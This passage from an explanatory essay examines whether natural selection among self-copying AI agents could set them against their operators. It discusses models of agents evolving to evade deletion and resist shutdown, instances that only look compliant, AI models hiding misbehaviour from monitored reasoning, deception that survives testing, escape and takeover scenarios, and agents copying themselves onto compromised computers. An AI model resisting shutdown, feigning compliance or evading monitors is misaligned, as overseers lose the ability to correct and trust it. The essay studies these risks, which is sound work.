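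In the example run, the agents normally don't conflict with the operator because they have a fixed amount of processor time and compete for it only with one another. If that limit fails or the operator wants the time back, a proxy goal of seeking processor time becomes opposed to the operator's interests.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection typically produces a drive to gather as many resources as possible and keep others from using them. The paper offers this as reassurance about present AI, which people select for usefulness and which tends to flatter its users instead of trying to dominate them. But the same reasoning gives cause for concern about the example run, where agents multiply by getting processor time and gain nothing by pleasing anyone. Even there, selection need not favour unlimited acquisition, because an agent may lose more copies by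 seizing and guarding another unit of processor time than it gains by using it.

An agent that can plan has more ways to compete. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others hold. Trade can be the most efficient. If an agent gets more processor time by sorting lists for the operator than by attacking her computer, it has no reason to attack it.

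### Surviving deletion

Suppose a memory holds 10,000 agents, and an operator uses a program that deletes 99 per cent of ordinary agents but cannot detect one mutant. The first purge leaves about 100 ordinary agents and the mutant. When the survivors refill the memory, about 99 of the agents are mutants. The second purge leaves about 99 of each kind, which grow back to 5,000 of each. The third leaves about 50 ordinary agents and 5,000 mutants, so the deletion program is now nearly useless. Ofria's programs evolved to pass his test in the same general way.

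Selection for avoiding deletion requires only copying, inherited differences and deletions that some agents survive. A purge that leaves no survivors can't select for any trait, and rare purges may not favour mutants that are better at surviving them. If the mutation also makes agents leave 1 per cent fewer copies per round, the mutants lose a hundredfold advantage from a purge in about 458 rounds. At one round per minute, purges more than about seven and a half hours apart would not make the mutants more common in the long run.

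Selection for surviving deletion could also shape what agents want. Suppose the deletion program always reads an agent's memory shortly before removing the agent. If agents learn from an inherited evaluation network, selection could favour networks that give a low score when another program reads the agent's memory. Agents with these networks would learn to move away from the program reading their memory, much as a young animal can flee a looming shape without understanding death. To the operator, this would look like the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro described, although the agents would know nothing about shutdown or the operator.

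### Cooperation among evolved agents

Natural selection doesn't produce only competition. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping another individual at a cost to oneself. Hamilton's rule states that such behaviour spreads when

rb > c

Here *c* is what the helper loses in fitness, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more alike they are genetically than two average members of the population. Suppose an agent in the example run gives up processor time in which it could have made one copy of itself, and the recipient uses the time to make three. If their relatedness is 0.5, the rule gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so helping spreads. If it is 0.25, the rule gives 0.75, and helping declines. The rule works because a relative probably carries the same inherited tendency to help, so helping can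 produce more copies of that tendency than the helper gives up.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule in simulated robots. Eight robots, modelled on real ones two centimetres wide, pushed food items towards a white wall. When a robot delivered an item, its neural network determined whether it kept the reward or split it equally among the other seven. Each robot inherited 33 numbers that set the connection strengths in its network. The researchers controlled relatedness by putting different mixtures of clones in each group, and set the costs and benefits by changing the rewards.

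Researchers tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each combination. The robots began by sharing about half their food. Sharing became common when relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, and rare when relatedness was lower. When the two were equal, sharing stayed at about half on average but varied much more between populations, as would be expected from chance. This rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, while its usual derivation assumes that mutations have small ones.

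Among unrelated robots, however, sharing stayed close to zero even when the robot that shared gave up only a hundredth of what the others gained. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes another experiment, which paired robots with either clones or unrelated partners. The clones evolved to help each other often, but the unrelated robots actively avoided helping. They helped less often than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partners.

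People are like the unrelated robots. An operator carries none of an agent's inherited code, so helping her makes no extra copies of the tendency to help. With *r* at zero, Hamilton's rule predicts that selection will work against any help that reduces the agent's own copying, however much it benefits her. Cooperation among agents could even make her position worse. Suppose an agent hides a rare clone from deletion, and this takes the time it needs to make one copy of itself. If the clone goes on to make two copies, selection favours hiding it.

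Unrelated individuals can still cooperate when the helper gains too. Floreano and Keller call help "altruism" when it costs the helper fitness and "cooperation" when both sides benefit. They describe an earlier experiment in which robots pushed tokens for points. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned every robot in the group a point, while a small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robots evolved to push large tokens together when there were no small ones, but unrelated robots pushed the small ones when both kinds were available. Selection could likewise favour helping people if doing so were also the agents' best way to multiply.

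### When helping people pays

Butler expected machines to be kind because they would depend on people. Lo and Zhao, in a draft dated 18 November 2026, model when such dependence would be enough to make them so. Their AI population is made up of instances, each a fixed amount of computation that can run one copy of a model. An aligned instance uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed one uses all of them to replicate. "Aligned" describes only behaviour here, so an instance can be aligned without having goals or understanding people.

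In normal times, self-directed instances multiply faster than aligned ones. Aligned instances may make people healthier or richer, but that helps every lineage that depends on people, including those that contributed nothing. Shared failures can favor aligned instances. Instances of the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable all of them at once. If people prefer to restore the instances that served them, aligned instances are more likely to return after such a failure.

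In the version without rewards in normal times, the long-run growth rate of a lineage per generation is

I(f) = p ln[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]

- **f** is the share of the lineage's instances that behave in an aligned way, which later generations inherit.
- **p** is the chance that a shared failure occurs in a given generation.
- **s** is targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore an aligned instance after a failure. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s.
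- **h_H** is the number of offspring that an instance gains if people restore it, and **h_A** is the number it leaves after a failure by restoring itself.
- **m** is the number of offspring a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation, and **c** is now the fraction of that number which an aligned instance gives up.

The square brackets contain the lineage's average offspring per instance during a failure and in a normal generation. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so a lineage that leaves no offspring in one generation dies out however well it did before. Selection favours the value of *f* that maximises I(f).

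Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02), complete alignment reduces a lineage's offspring by 10 per cent in every normal generation (c = 0.10), people target perfectly (s = 1) and instances can't restore themselves (h_A = 0). A completely self-directed lineage dies in the first failure, while a completely aligned one survives but grows more slowly between failures. The best aligned share is p/c, or 0.2. Over 100 generations with two failures, a lineage with that share ends up about 170 times as large as a completely aligned one that started at the same size.

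Selection favours some alignment only if people are accurate enough, which requires targeting accuracy to exceed

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] ÷ [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Instances must also be dependent enough on people. The ratio of self-restoration to human restoration, h_A/h_H, has to stay below

h_max = (2s − 1)p ÷ [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With the same failure rate and cost, alignment requires people to target with more than 85.5 per cent accuracy, even if instances can't restore themselves at all. If people target perfectly, alignment disappears once instances can restore themselves about 20 per cent as well as people can. At 90 per cent accuracy, that limit falls to about 6 per cent.

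Evolution can push a population past these limits. A lineage could spend resources on its own recovery instead of on serving people, and in the model, selection abruptly stops favoring alignment once self-recovery protects the lineage with fewer resources. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, each instance may get too little help for it to matter. People may also stop checking which instances helped them, because checking takes effort and, if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who check do worse than those who don't.

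### Too little alignment for people to survive

The aligned share that makes an AI lineage grow fastest may be smaller than the share people need. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows by itself, that aligned activity speeds its growth and that self-directed activity slows it. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can increase without limit, the required share is

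f_req = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where "harm" is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity and "benefit" that of a unit of aligned activity.

Suppose people target perfectly and instances can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can. With the same failure rate and cost, selection favours an aligned share of about 0.10, so alignment persists. But people survive in the long run only if aligned activity does nearly nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. If the two effects were equal, people would need an aligned share of 0.5, so the human population would shrink towards zero even though a tenth of the AI population kept serving it.

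This outcome requires an AI population that can outgrow the human population without human help. If instances depend entirely on people to restore them, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, each failure cuts the AI population more deeply, and the harm to people falls. In the model, such an AI population can't reduce the human population to zero, even if its aligned share is too small for the human population to keep growing. This partly supports Butler's hope, since complete dependence protects people in the model even when it doesn't make the machines kind enough.

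Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of simulations, human help became more effective as the human population grew, which encouraged alignment, but the harm AIs still caused became more serious as their population grew. Alignment reached the required share within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated sequences of failures, all with the same starting point.

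### Penalties and the end of control

People can also try to enforce alignment by restricting the replication of instances they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited strategies under this penalty. Self-directed instances ignore it, compliant instances serve people, a third group only looks compliant, and a fourth replicates where people can't restrict it. In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces an instance's offspring by 10 per cent, looking compliant by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. People misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives each strategy's growth relative to that of an unpenalised self-directed instance.

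| Offspring lost when people judge an instance self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Apparently compliant | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 per cent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 per cent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Selection favours real compliance only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty makes self-direction worth the risk. A stronger one hurts compliant instances that people misjudge, while those that put effort into looking compliant avoid it altogether. If people misjudged only one instance in twenty, any penalty above about 11 per cent would favour real compliance. But if looking compliant took less effort than complying, no penalty would favour real compliance.

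No instance in this model has to deceive anyone deliberately. Lo and Zhao see a parallel in a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised misbehaviour visible in AI models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the AI models kept misbehaving but stopped showing it in their reasoning. They changed through training rather than through competition between self-replicators, so the parallel supports the model's general logic more than its numbers.

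Once the penalties end, the population moves towards the aligned share that the remaining incentives favour, provided a lineage with that share still exists. If people restore instances regardless of what they did and offer no other rewards, every aligned lineage loses ground to a completely self-directed one. If full alignment puts a lineage at a 5 per cent disadvantage per generation and failures are rare, the ratio of its size to that of the self-directed lineage falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value over 50 AI generations, taken here as one human generation. In the example run, with one AI generation a minute, this ratio would halve about every 14 minutes.

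When people continue to favour aligned instances, the aligned share can fall slowly enough to mislead them. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation after control ended, but the long-run values were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach those values.

### What the conclusions depend on

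If helping people puts a lineage at a disadvantage and people treat helpful and unhelpful lineages alike, selection removes the help. This result needs few assumptions. Lo and Zhao's conclusions about human survival need much stronger ones, namely that self-directed activity harms people and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. Their model therefore shows when selection would preserve help despite the disadvantage, and what would follow if the absence of help were harmful, but it can't show that evolved systems would harm their creators.

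The intermediate aligned shares also depend on instances of the same lineage acting independently. If they all act together, a lineage can't insure itself by having only some of them serve people, so selection normally favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, full alignment then survives only if instances are less than 0.6 per cent as good as people at restoring instances. In the main model, some alignment survives as long as that figure is below 20 per cent. Copies of one language model with the same instructions may well behave this uniformly.

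Lo and Zhao have no good estimates of the model's inputs, so they drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that instances couldn't restore themselves and that people offered no rewards in normal times. The aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. This figure depends heavily on the ranges chosen, so it is not a probability of human survival. It rose to 99.7 per cent when they relaxed four of the ranges together.

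Rewards in normal times also matter a great deal. When people rewarded chosen instances with extra offspring worth 20 per cent of normal output, the figure rose from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent with the ranges unchanged. If the reward is large enough to make up for the offspring lost through alignment, selection favours full alignment even when failures are rare. For a loss of 10 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough.

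Rewards would be especially important in the example run because its generations are short. Suppose the whole system crashes once a month and the operator restores only the agents that helped her. At one generation a minute, the chance of a crash in any generation is about 1 in 43,200. If helping reduces an agent's reproduction by 10 per cent, restoration alone could keep at most about 0.023 per cent of agents aligned. An operator who gave agents extra processor time whenever they did useful work could favour helpfulness every minute instead of once a month.

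## Does conflict depend on deliberate design choices?

Lo and Zhao's calculations start from AI systems that already copy themselves. Somebody has to create such a population or fail to prevent one, but the argument's fifth premise is that conflict can follow without anyone intending it. The researcher who starts the example run chooses open selection, but in the harder cases it arises from ordinary business decisions or follows an escape, without anyone choosing it.

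### The claim that AI lacks a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that people who fear domineering machines confuse intelligence with a wish for power. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, whatever the end is. In his view, humans have both intelligence and a taste for dominance because natural selection, a competitive process, produced the two together, but an engineer who builds an intelligent machine does not need to add a taste for dominance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019. In Boudry and Friederich's summary, there is no reason to expect human-like drives in digital systems, even ones that surpass people in every respect, because natural selection will not have produced those systems.

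This reassurance doesn't cover systems that did evolve, because it depends on AI having no evolutionary past. Boudry and Friederich reason similarly that any intelligent aliens probably evolved, or their designers did, so they could well share our selfishness and hunger for power. The agents in the example run also evolved, so they raise the same concern. Pinker's distinction still applies to them, though, because selection for copying need not make an agent intelligent, and an agent that seeks processor time may be too simple to do anything alarming to get it.

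Whether LeCun and Zador are right about other AI systems depends on whether ordinary AI development is itself a kind of natural selection.

### Competition among developers

Hendrycks argues that a competitive AI industry meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Agents vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different jobs. Heredity, which he calls retention, occurs when developers base a new version on an old one, reuse its training data or imitate a rival. Fitness differs because customers adopt some agents more than others. None of this requires an AI system to copy itself. In his example, users abandoned Internet Explorer as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design had therefore spread into a rival's product.

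Hendrycks relies here on the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + 𝔼[w × d] ÷ w̄

- **z** is how strongly a version has the trait, **w** is the number of successors it leaves, and **w̄** is the average of w.
- **Cov(w, z)**, the covariance, is positive if versions with more of the trait leave more successors.
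- **d** is the average difference in the trait between a version's successors and the version itself, and **𝔼** is the average over all versions.

The first term measures selection, and the second measures whatever else changes the trait between versions, such as retraining. The equation is the same whether a customer, an engineer or a shortage of memory determines how many successors a version leaves.

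Hendrycks's clearest example of an unintended result involves two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. Managers will switch off the easy one more often, so after a few years a larger share of the systems still running will be hard to switch off, though nobody intended this. Oversight could also weaken without anyone planning it. He expects people to check an agent's work carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months without a correction.

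Hendrycks also argues from history that competition makes developers give up control for performance. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which made it stronger and more versatile but harder to understand, and large language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. These examples are decent evidence that AI systems have become less transparent, but they don't show that competition has produced systems with selfish aims.

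"Selfish" is also broader in his paper than in ordinary speech. It means behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He counts an AI that takes over somebody's job, and by that standard a power loom would be selfish too. The broad meaning makes his conclusion easier to defend, but a population can be selfish in this sense without having goals opposed to its creators'.

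### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that meeting them is only a minimum. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are another because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. The table applies four of these dimensions to commercial AI and adds the example run.

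| Dimension | Typical biological evolution | Commercial AI development | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns | Small |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation | Engineers who can foresee some of the effects | Copying errors |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | From earlier products, including rivals' | From the parent |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators | Nobody |

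Boudry and Friederich think the selectors matter most, because people with foresight change what selection favours even when the variation is random. No person approves the copies in the example run, so in that respect it is as Darwinian as bacteria evolving in a dish. If language models wrote the mutations, the size and source of the changes would be more like those in commercial development, but there would still be no person approving the copies.

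They add that selection weakens when lineages borrow freely from one another, as AI companies do, though borrowing can also let virus-like code spread.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection that people do the selecting. He replies in an appendix that people who seem to be in control often pick whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He writes that anyone who calls natural selection negligible must argue either that it will not occur or that AI systems will adapt slowly, with little variety and little competition.

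Darwin described a case between these positions, which he called unconscious selection. People keep some animals and not others without meaning to change the breed, whereas in methodical selection a breeder aims at a particular result. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection only in passing, but it matters most for the fifth premise. A farmer who always eats the hen that is easiest to catch will eventually have hens that are hard to catch. This is breeding, because he chose which hens to eat, but he never wanted the result. Managers who switch off whichever AI system is easiest to switch off are likewise selecting for systems that are hard to switch off.

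### Whether markets can breed for safety

Boudry and Friederich argue that what competition favours depends on what customers, courts and regulators punish. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and an accident can ruin an airline's reputation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although some critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would erode safety standards.

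These industries had an advantage that AI developers may lack. A plane crash is conspicuous, and investigators can usually find out who was at fault. A company whose AI system is hard to switch off may have no problems as a result until it wants to switch the system off.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could go wrong in many more ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand neural networks. On the second point, Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders were similarly ignorant for most of history. Potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, but breeders still chose which potatoes to plant, and their ignorance did not turn breeding into a competition that rewarded harm.

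The Price equation shows how effective correction would have to be. Suppose half the AI agents in use are cautious and half are reckless. Each cautious agent leaves one successor, while each reckless one leaves 1.2 because it earns more. Selection alone raises the reckless share from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation. If developers catch one in ten of the reckless agents' successors and retrain it to be cautious, the equation's second term subtracts 5.5 percentage points, so the share falls to 49.1 per cent. The share then keeps falling until it levels off at 40 per cent. To eliminate recklessness, developers would have to catch at least one reckless successor in six. That might be easy if the recklessness is visible, but they might catch none if the agents are reckless only when unobserved.

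An agent that understood how people select AI systems might hide the traits they select against. Boudry and Friederich accept this possibility but find it circular as an explanation of selfishness, since an agent would need a selfish aim before it had a reason to hide one. This is a fair objection to the claim that evolution creates the aim, but an accident of training could create it instead, and breeding could then fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich agree that such cases might be catastrophic but set them aside as not Darwinian.

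They also concede that AI could go feral without anyone choosing it. Somebody might set up open selection on purpose, as in a story by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory that builds the winners' offspring. But human error, or some route that nobody has considered, could also release AI systems. They doubt that blind selection would follow even after such a release, because a superintelligent system could plan its own evolution. The difference may be slight for people, because a system that picks its successors for its own purposes has escaped human control over its breeding as completely as one whose successors survive by speed and luck.

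### The 2026 exchange

Müller and colleagues took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. Boudry answered their objections one by one in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Quillette published a version of his essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and in July PNAS printed a condensed letter from him with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Both sides accept the distinction between breeding and open selection, but they disagree about how well breeding will work on AI and how soon it might break down.

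### Breeding for intelligence and for docility

Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, argue that comparing AI systems with domesticated animals is misleading. Farmers selected animals and crops for traits such as fur colour or stalk size, which had no effect on who was in control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

This understates what breeders did, since they also made many dogs obedient. Boudry's own counterexample is chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than before.

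The example supports Pinker's point that ability does not bring ambition. But it is a poor test of the worry about control, because skill at chess is useful only for chess. A stronger programming agent, by contrast, is probably better at finding a hole in its sandbox, and it could use that ability to complete an ordinary task.

Developers could select for docility as well as intelligence, but this would slow their progress in intelligence. Suppose each developer keeps one candidate in 100, and the two traits vary independently along bell curves. A developer who selects only for intelligence keeps candidates that average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in that trait. A developer who requires candidates to be in the top tenth for both traits also keeps about one in 100, but their intelligence averages only 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The less careful developer therefore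 advances about 1.5 times as fast. Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off of this kind between usefulness and controllability in their reply, and the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes would do the most damage where developers face this trade-off.

Boudry argues that a desire for dominance or self-preservation must either be programmed directly or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Commercial AI has not undergone such selection, but the example run would complete thousands of generations within days.

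### Many breeders

Anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published the parameters. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who think that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology" because so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that thousands of people, often without a plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He adds that breeders who want different things will pull AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that all of it becomes selfish.

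A trait that helps an agent under almost any breeder, such as being easy to copy or hard to remove, can spread even though the breeders' different tastes cancel out where they disagree. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists select agents for 1,000 different purposes, and agents that are hard to remove leave 5 per cent more copies per round, whatever their purpose. The share of such agents will grow from 1 per cent to half in about 94 rounds, even if no hobbyist prefers them.

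The dispute then turns to what the later breeders want. The three authors argue that even if an AI company selects for docility, a social media platform may select for agents that hold people's attention, and criminals may select for agents that get past filters. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but attributes the harm to human intentions, as with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. He also rejects their suggestion that sugar beet might have been controlling the farmers who bred it for sweetness, arguing that the farmers' liking for sugar is enough to explain the beet.

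He is right about the beet, and about criminals who know what they are breeding. The platform is a harder case. Its managers intend to hold people's attention, and if frightening people is the best way to do that, selection will lead to it whether or not any manager thought of it. This is gaming of a fitness measure, and it can happen without anyone choosing the behaviour, even though using the measure was a deliberate choice.

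### Judging systems by their behaviour

Breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by what it does, because they will not understand how it works. Müller and colleagues call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and warn that it limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that dog breeders selected on outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

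The comparison with dogs leaves out how many copies of an AI system can share a fault. A dangerous quirk in a dog starts with one animal, and its owner will probably notice before it has many puppies. If a developer runs 3,000 tests of an AI system and sees no catastrophic failure, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If customers then use the system a million times a day, her test results are consistent with as many as 1,000 failures a day.

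The limits are tighter still if a system behaves differently when people test it. The April paper claimed that AI systems already show "deceptive competence" and hidden triggers that survive safety training. Boudry complains that it gave no reference for this. He thinks language models produce deceptive text when the context calls for it, much as they would write declarations of love in a romance. He adds that deception lowers a model's fitness, since companies retrain models that show it. But companies can respond only to deception they detect, so testing leaves the skilful deceivers in place, just as Ofria's test left the fast copiers it failed to detect.

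### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step from breeding towards open selection, but Boudry points out that people still set the benchmarks used to select which of its agents reproduce. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history.

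The three authors replied that Boudry had missed their point. They meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, since many epidemiologists expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks predicting which feral AI systems might cause trouble will be equally hard. This weakens his opponents' claim about foresight, but it also weakens the idea that conflict requires a deliberate choice, because people can't deliberately choose or avoid a route they haven't foreseen.

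Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some AI agents can already copy themselves, including onto computers they have broken into. Müller and colleagues, who cite two of these studies, say that evolution did not produce this ability but that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Copying in a test falls well short of an evolving population, in which copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and survive long enough for the differences to matter. Agents can also exceed their authorisation without any open selection, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

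Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through accident or malice, so he does not think that open selection has to be a design choice. But he disputes that this will happen soon or that it would end the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to do much of the hunting of feral ones. He acknowledges one exception to the rule that predators rarely exterminate their prey, the large mammals that our ancestors wiped out in the late Pleistocene. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, not just with large, dumb animals.

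One of his readers adds that there can be no wild AI, only feral AI. Feral dogs are less anti-human than wolves because their ancestors were pets, so feral AI might also keep much of its docility for a while. How long depends on the length of a generation and on how much docility reduces an agent's reproduction. If docile agents have a 5 per cent disadvantage, the ratio of docile to other agents halves within a quarter of an hour in the example run. If a generation takes a month, halving takes more than a year, which gives people time to respond. The history of disease suggests they would need that time. Smallpox, the example in Quillette, is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it took centuries of effort.

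Because so little is known about the timing, both sides discuss how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think governments should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to deaths from air pollution, and for delays to the AstraZeneca vaccine, which prevented more blood clots than it caused.

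Boudry's examples are reasons not to restrict AI in general because of a remote danger. They are weak reasons not to restrict the release of self-replicating agents, since people would give up very little, and Boudry supports banning such releases.

### Selection on machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling AI, makes a broader claim than anyone in the PNAS exchange. He argues that selection would act on a sufficiently independent AI whatever its designers intended, even if it were a single unified system. Such an AI would sustain itself without people, mining and refining its own materials, making its own chips and generating its own power. Its parts wear out, so it has to keep producing new ones. The parts and the programs stored on them differ slightly, and some differences help a part last longer or bring about more parts like itself. Those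 variants become more common, so an apparently single machine contains an evolving population.

A control system could remove harmful variants only if it detected their effects, and Ellen thinks there would be far too many effects to track. Hardware also tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill humans. Selection would therefore favor changes that maintain the machinery and escape correction, including those that make the planet uninhabitable for humans. He expects this to end in human extinction within a few hundred years at most, although he doubts anyone will build such a system in the next few years.

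The basic mechanism is sound, since parts that differ in how well they persist will change in frequency unless something stops them. The timescale is much more doubtful. If parts last five years and a variant has a 1 per cent advantage, the variant takes about 926 replacement cycles, or 4,600 years, to grow from one in 10,000 parts to half of them. With a 10 per cent advantage, it still takes nearly 500 years. Ellen also calculates that if energy use keeps growing at its past rate, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. Any industry that kept growing at that rate would cause the same problem, whether or not it evolved.

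Software variants could spread much faster than hardware ones, but the system could compare each copy with a stored original and discard any that differed. Ellen answers that this would catch copying errors but not the changes an AI makes as it learns, whose harmful effects may appear only in unusual circumstances. He is right that a stored original doesn't solve this problem, which is again one of rare failures. His critics reply that an AI able to run a whole industrial economy might be very good at noticing its own drift. One of them expects it to limit errors so well that the effect would not be measurable before the Sun dies.

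If Ellen is right, opposed outcomes can evolve without anyone choosing copying or competition, but only if someone builds a machine economy that can do without people, or lets one grow. The agents in the example run are nowhere near that independent, since they need an operator to pay for electricity and replace broken memory.

### Which conditions somebody has to choose

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeding and open selection until it has measurable thresholds. They want assessors to examine the whole system around the model as well as the model itself. As a first step, the table below divides the problem into five conditions. The first three are enough for open selection, persistence gives selection time to work, and outside access lets the results affect people beyond the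 experiment.

| Condition | Must somebody choose it? | Can it arise by accident? | Can commercial pressure lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | No, though most programs can't do it unless somebody adds the ability | Yes, from random code in a suitable language, or when a capable agent copies itself as a step in a task | Yes, because companies want agents that can start helpers |
| Heritable variation | No | Yes, through copying errors or through notes that copies inherit | Yes, because users customise agents and want them to learn |
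| Selection without human approval | No | Yes, after an escape or when nobody checks the copies | Yes, because approving every copy takes time and money |
| Persistence | No | Yes, on forgotten accounts or in backups | Yes, because customers want agents that are always available |
| Outside access | Usually, because somebody has to connect the system | Yes, through a flaw in the sandbox | Yes, because an agent without it can do little useful work |

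The researcher in the example run chooses the first four conditions herself, so only outside access could arise by accident. A company that sells AI agents grants outside access on purpose, and the other four conditions may follow from its decisions about cost and convenience. The company's column is based on reasoning about incentives. Neither side in the PNAS exchange points to a population of AI agents outside a laboratory that meets all five conditions.

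Self-copying has long looked like the hardest condition to meet. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, a 2022 commentary, recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The commentary rejects this unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Copying software onto a rented server does not meet that standard, because people still build the server. But such copying is enough for selection among programs, which need only a supply of computers, as a virus needs only a supply of cells.

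Language models may acquire heritable variation more easily than the programs in Tierra did. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary on the April paper, describes how a model might predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that provides it. Such a change would result from the model's own prediction rather than from an accident or a person's decision.

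The five conditions are linked, because a single change can make several of them more likely. An agent that can break into other computers gains outside access, room for its copies and a better chance of persisting. A company that stops reviewing its agents to save money also makes several of the other conditions more likely. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all five would hold together only about 3 per cent of the time. The links between them make that estimate too low.

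Several small decisions, each made for a sensible reason, could add up to open selection without anyone choosing it. Suppose a company lets its customer-service agents start helper agents when queues are long. Each helper inherits its parent's notes and adds to them. A helper shuts down after an hour without a task, but any helper can give another one a task. All of them can use the web, because customers ask about deliveries. Notes that lead helpers to set one another pointless tasks will then spread, since those helpers keep running and start more helpers. In practice, the company would probably notice the rising bill long before any agents evolved that could resist being switched off.

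## How to design an evolution experiment to lower the risk

A company can gradually end up with open selection through a series of convenient decisions, but a researcher planning an experiment makes most of the important decisions before the first agent runs. She decides who copies the agents, which traits selection favours, what the simulated world rewards, what the agents can learn about the outside world or reach in it, and when to stop. Any precaution can fail, so she also needs to know how to recognise each failure.

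### Who does the copying

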